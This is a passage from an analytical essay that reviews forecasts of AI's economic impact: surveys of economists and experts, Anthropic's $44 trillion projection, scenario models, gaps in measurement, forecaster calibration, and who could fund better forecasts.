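| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% (1.0% to 7.0%) |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 4.5% (2.5% to 7.1%) |

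Every group expects AI to improve a great deal, yet their growth forecasts barely differ from the recent US rate of 2.4% a year. They are still higher than most official and private forecasts, which are around 2%. Economists attributed the small effect mainly to delay, since electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

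Economists gave a 14% chance to rapid progress, in which machines outperform people at most work. They expect growth of 3.5% a year in that case. Karger and colleagues calculate that this growth would compound to make the US economy 25% larger in 2050 than in the economists' overall forecast. The economists also expect only 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by then, compared with about 62% now.

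### Where the disagreement is

The economist Tom Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve but mostly agree on the economics. Karger and colleagues separated these two sources of disagreement and found that the economics matters more in long-run forecasts.

A rough calculation with the economists' numbers for 2025–29 shows why this can happen. If rapid AI progress has a 14% chance and brings 3.3% growth, and growth is otherwise about 2.4%, the average is 2.5%. Doubling the chance of rapid progress to 28% raises that average by only about 0.1 percentage points. But if rapid progress brought 10% growth instead of 3.3%, the average would rise by 0.9 points with the chance still at 14%. Someone who believes in explosive growth can therefore agree with the economists about the chance of rapid AI progress and still disagree with their growth forecast.

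The finding depends on the economists all picturing the same thing when they read "rapid progress". If some imagined a much more capable AI than others did, a disagreement about AI would look like one about economics.

Karger and colleagues also asked economists to forecast the effects of specific policies. The economists expected that a "Manhattan Project for AI", with about $120 billion a year of extra federal spending on AI, would add roughly 0.2 percentage points to annual growth by 2030. This estimate is more useful to a finance ministry than an estimate of AI's total value, because it concerns the effect of the government's own spending.

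The survey has weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts whom Karger and colleagues invited finished it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known names. The prizes went to the best written explanations, so nobody earned more for being accurate. The 14% comes from asking respondents to predict which scenario a panel of experts would later choose as the best match, so it is not quite the probability of rapid progress. Respondents who expected even less progress than the slow scenario still had to pick one of the three. The Forecasting Research Institute had already had to correct its description of a similar question in *Introducing LEAP*.

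### Later results from the same institute

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers repeatedly over three years. *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports their forecasts of economic growth from June and July 2026. The median expert expected advanced economies as a whole to grow by 5% in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, compared with about 2% a year over the past two decades, and gave a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. For developing economies, the median forecast was close to 6%, hardly more than their growth rate in the 2000s.

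The panel also forecast part of AI's consumer surplus, which researchers can estimate by asking people how much money they would accept to give up a product for a month. The median expert predicted that American chatbot users would ask for about $450 on average in 2026, rising to $1,500 in 2030 if progress is rapid. A minority of heavy users raises the average, so the typical user would ask for less.

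Headline projections rarely include losses, but the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel forecast those too. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. Econbrowser reports that macroeconomists in the FT-Booth survey named a collapse in AI spending as the likely cause of the next American recession, and that their most common answer for when it would come was 2029 or later.

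At least one question was poorly designed. According to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026), roughly four in five people in each group thought the world would still look "much like" 2026 at the end of 2030, a prediction that is hard to grade because "much like" is vague.

### Forty-four trillion dollars

In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank that AI could expand the US economy from just over $30 trillion now to $44 trillion by 2030. Reuters' *Anthropic’s Clark says AI’s impact accelerating quickly* (2026) described this as growth that one of the company's economic models was "forecasting", and quoted Clark as saying that it "sounds very outlandish".

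*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) gives $44 trillion for its extreme scenario, $36.3 trillion for its substantial one and $34.1 trillion for its modest one, all at 2025 prices. The paper states that the scenarios "are not predictions, and we attach no probabilities to them". Without AI, the same model gives about $33.5 trillion, so roughly $3 trillion of the rise to $44 trillion would happen anyway.

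To reach $44 trillion, the economy would have to grow by about 10% a year for four years. The median economist in Karger and colleagues' survey put the 90th percentile for growth in 2025–29 at 5.5%, even with rapid progress. Clark had earlier predicted growth of 3% to 5%, according to Conversations with Tyler's *Jack Clark on AI's Uneven Impact (Ep. 242)*. Four years of that would give an economy of roughly $34 trillion to $37 trillion. A month before the meeting in Bangkok, he said in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) that the technology would keep advancing very fast but that its spread would be harder. Even a rough probability for the $44 trillion figure would have clarified how it fits with these views.

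An economic model that people can adjust is more useful than a single projection. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lets anyone enter their own assumptions about what AI will be able to do, how widely people will use it, how much it will do on its own, how much more productive it will make its users, and how long displaced workers will take to find new jobs. The tool then calculates GDP, wages and unemployment in 2030. GATE, a similar online model from the research group Epoch AI, also calculates how much companies would invest in computing. Two people who disagree about AI's value can use such a tool to find out which assumption they disagree on.

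Users can't change some assumptions, though, such as how easily cheap AI work can make up for work that AI can't do. Korinek and colleagues assume that this is difficult, which lowers projected growth, but they acknowledge that published estimates vary widely. They also leave out rapid advances in robots and some of the ways AI could speed up research. Among economists who reviewed a draft, some saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the modest one understated effects already visible in the data.

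### The data forecasters lack

Even well-designed forecasts depend on good measurements, and the usual measure of AI adoption, the share of workers who use it, is a poor one. In 2024 about a quarter of American workers used generative AI at work, but Karger and colleagues put the share of working hours it assisted at only 3.35%. The share of hours is closer to what matters for productivity. Economists expect it to reach 10.1% by 2030, or 24.2% if progress is rapid. A statistical agency that measured it every year could tell them long before 2030 whether their forecasts were on track.

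Forecasters also need to know how often AI succeeds at the tasks people give it, and how much time people spend checking the results. Anthropic's Economic Index estimates success rates for different kinds of task, but its data come from users of Anthropic's products, and the company has an interest in how the results look. Public surveys of firms that use any AI system would be slower and more expensive, but easier to trust.

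In July 2026 more than 200 economists, executives and researchers, including Daron Acemoglu, Paul Krugman and Joseph Stiglitz, urged policymakers to make research on AI's economic effects a priority, according to Fortune's *Anthropic’s new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect is among the lowest, so support for this research extends beyond people who expect a boom.

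### Can anyone be calibrated about AI?

Good forecasting practice may not help much if AI is unlike any earlier technology. No earlier machine could do most mental work, including the research that produces better machines, so electricity and computers may be the wrong reference class. Forecasters can allow for this by giving extreme outcomes some probability, as the LEAP experts did when they gave 10% growth a one-in-ten chance. But nobody can check that estimate against past cases, because no advanced economy has grown that fast for a decade. It is a judgement, and two forecasters could reasonably put the chance at 2% and 30%.

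Feedback on forecasts is also slow. In Korinek and colleagues' model, almost all of the difference between the scenarios appears after 2027. But Korinek told Axios (*New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026) that the next year or two would show how quickly capabilities, adoption and productivity were advancing. These measures could be informative even if GDP looks normal, which is another reason to forecast them separately.

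Measuring calibration takes many forecasts. A forecaster whose 80% ranges contain the outcome only half the time would still get seven or more of ten independent forecasts right about one time in six. Economic forecasts for 2030 aren't independent. One financial crisis could make forecasts for ten countries all fail, and those ten misses would provide little more evidence about the forecaster's calibration than a single miss.

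One way to find good long-range forecasters sooner is to grade people on questions about next year and then trust the best of them about 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes to do this, according to its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. This would work only if skill at short-range questions carries over to long-range ones, which nobody has shown. Even the short-range results don't clearly identify whom to trust. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, also from the institute, reports that superforecasters and subject experts were about equally accurate on 38 questions from the institute's 2022 tournament.

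AI systems are now good forecasters, which could make better-calibrated forecasting much cheaper. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson 2026), ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by a margin so small that it could easily be chance. The questions, however, were ordinary ones whose answers were soon known. Forecasting AI's economic effect means answering a conditional question about a distant year. Alexander reports that about a year ago the institute tested AI systems on conditional questions, and they did significantly worse. Newer systems are probably better, but he found no expert who would say by how much.

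### When caution is the mistake

The forecasts criticized so far were mostly too high, but over the past 18 months most forecasters underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with what AI systems later achieved. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and the heads of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic.

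The Millennium Prize Problems are seven famous mathematics questions, each with a $1 million prize. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2025 the median expert on the LEAP panel gave a 60% chance that AI would solve one, or substantially help to, by 2040. In the summer of 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one that year, but AI solved one before the year ended.

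The usual score for such yes-or-no forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the result, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The 5% forecast scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.90, close to the worst possible score of 1. A 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. But Alexander writes that top forecasters have underestimated AI's progress every year, and bad luck doesn't explain a consistent error in one direction.

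AI has advanced faster than most forecasters expected, but economic growth has stayed close to normal, so it would be wrong to raise every GDP forecast by as much as the capability forecasts missed. Those misses do make the 14% probability that economists gave to rapid progress less reliable, since the survey closed in February 2026, before some of the year's largest advances. A government that plans only for 2.5% growth could be badly unprepared for mass unemployment among office workers, so the upper end of the forecast range matters more than the middle for this kind of planning.

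### Who could require it, and who could pay

Consultancies are unlikely to adopt these practices unprompted. A firm that publishes an 80% interval and a record of its past misses will look less confident than a rival that publishes one large number, and clients have asked forecasters for a single best guess even when they understood the case for a range. Clients could change this by asking to see how a firm's earlier projections turned out before paying for a new one.

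Governments have more power, because they quote these figures in their own strategies. A finance ministry could accept a projection in a spending request only if it came with a baseline, a probability and the results of the publisher's earlier forecasts. Securities regulators could require a company that cites a total addressable market in its prospectus to state how much of that market it expects to win and by when, and to report its progress each year. Investors would then have a number to check, even if the company still claimed a market of $30 trillion.

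Better forecasts don't have to be expensive. If respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey took the average eight hours, their fees and prizes came to roughly $160,000, not counting the researchers' time. By comparison, the large cloud companies plan to raise their yearly capital spending by $500 billion above its 2026 level, according to Econbrowser. A grant from Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for the survey, and Anthropic paid for its own model. Both funders have strong views on AI, as would most others willing to pay. A central bank or statistical office would be a more neutral sponsor, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago already employs one of the survey's two lead authors.
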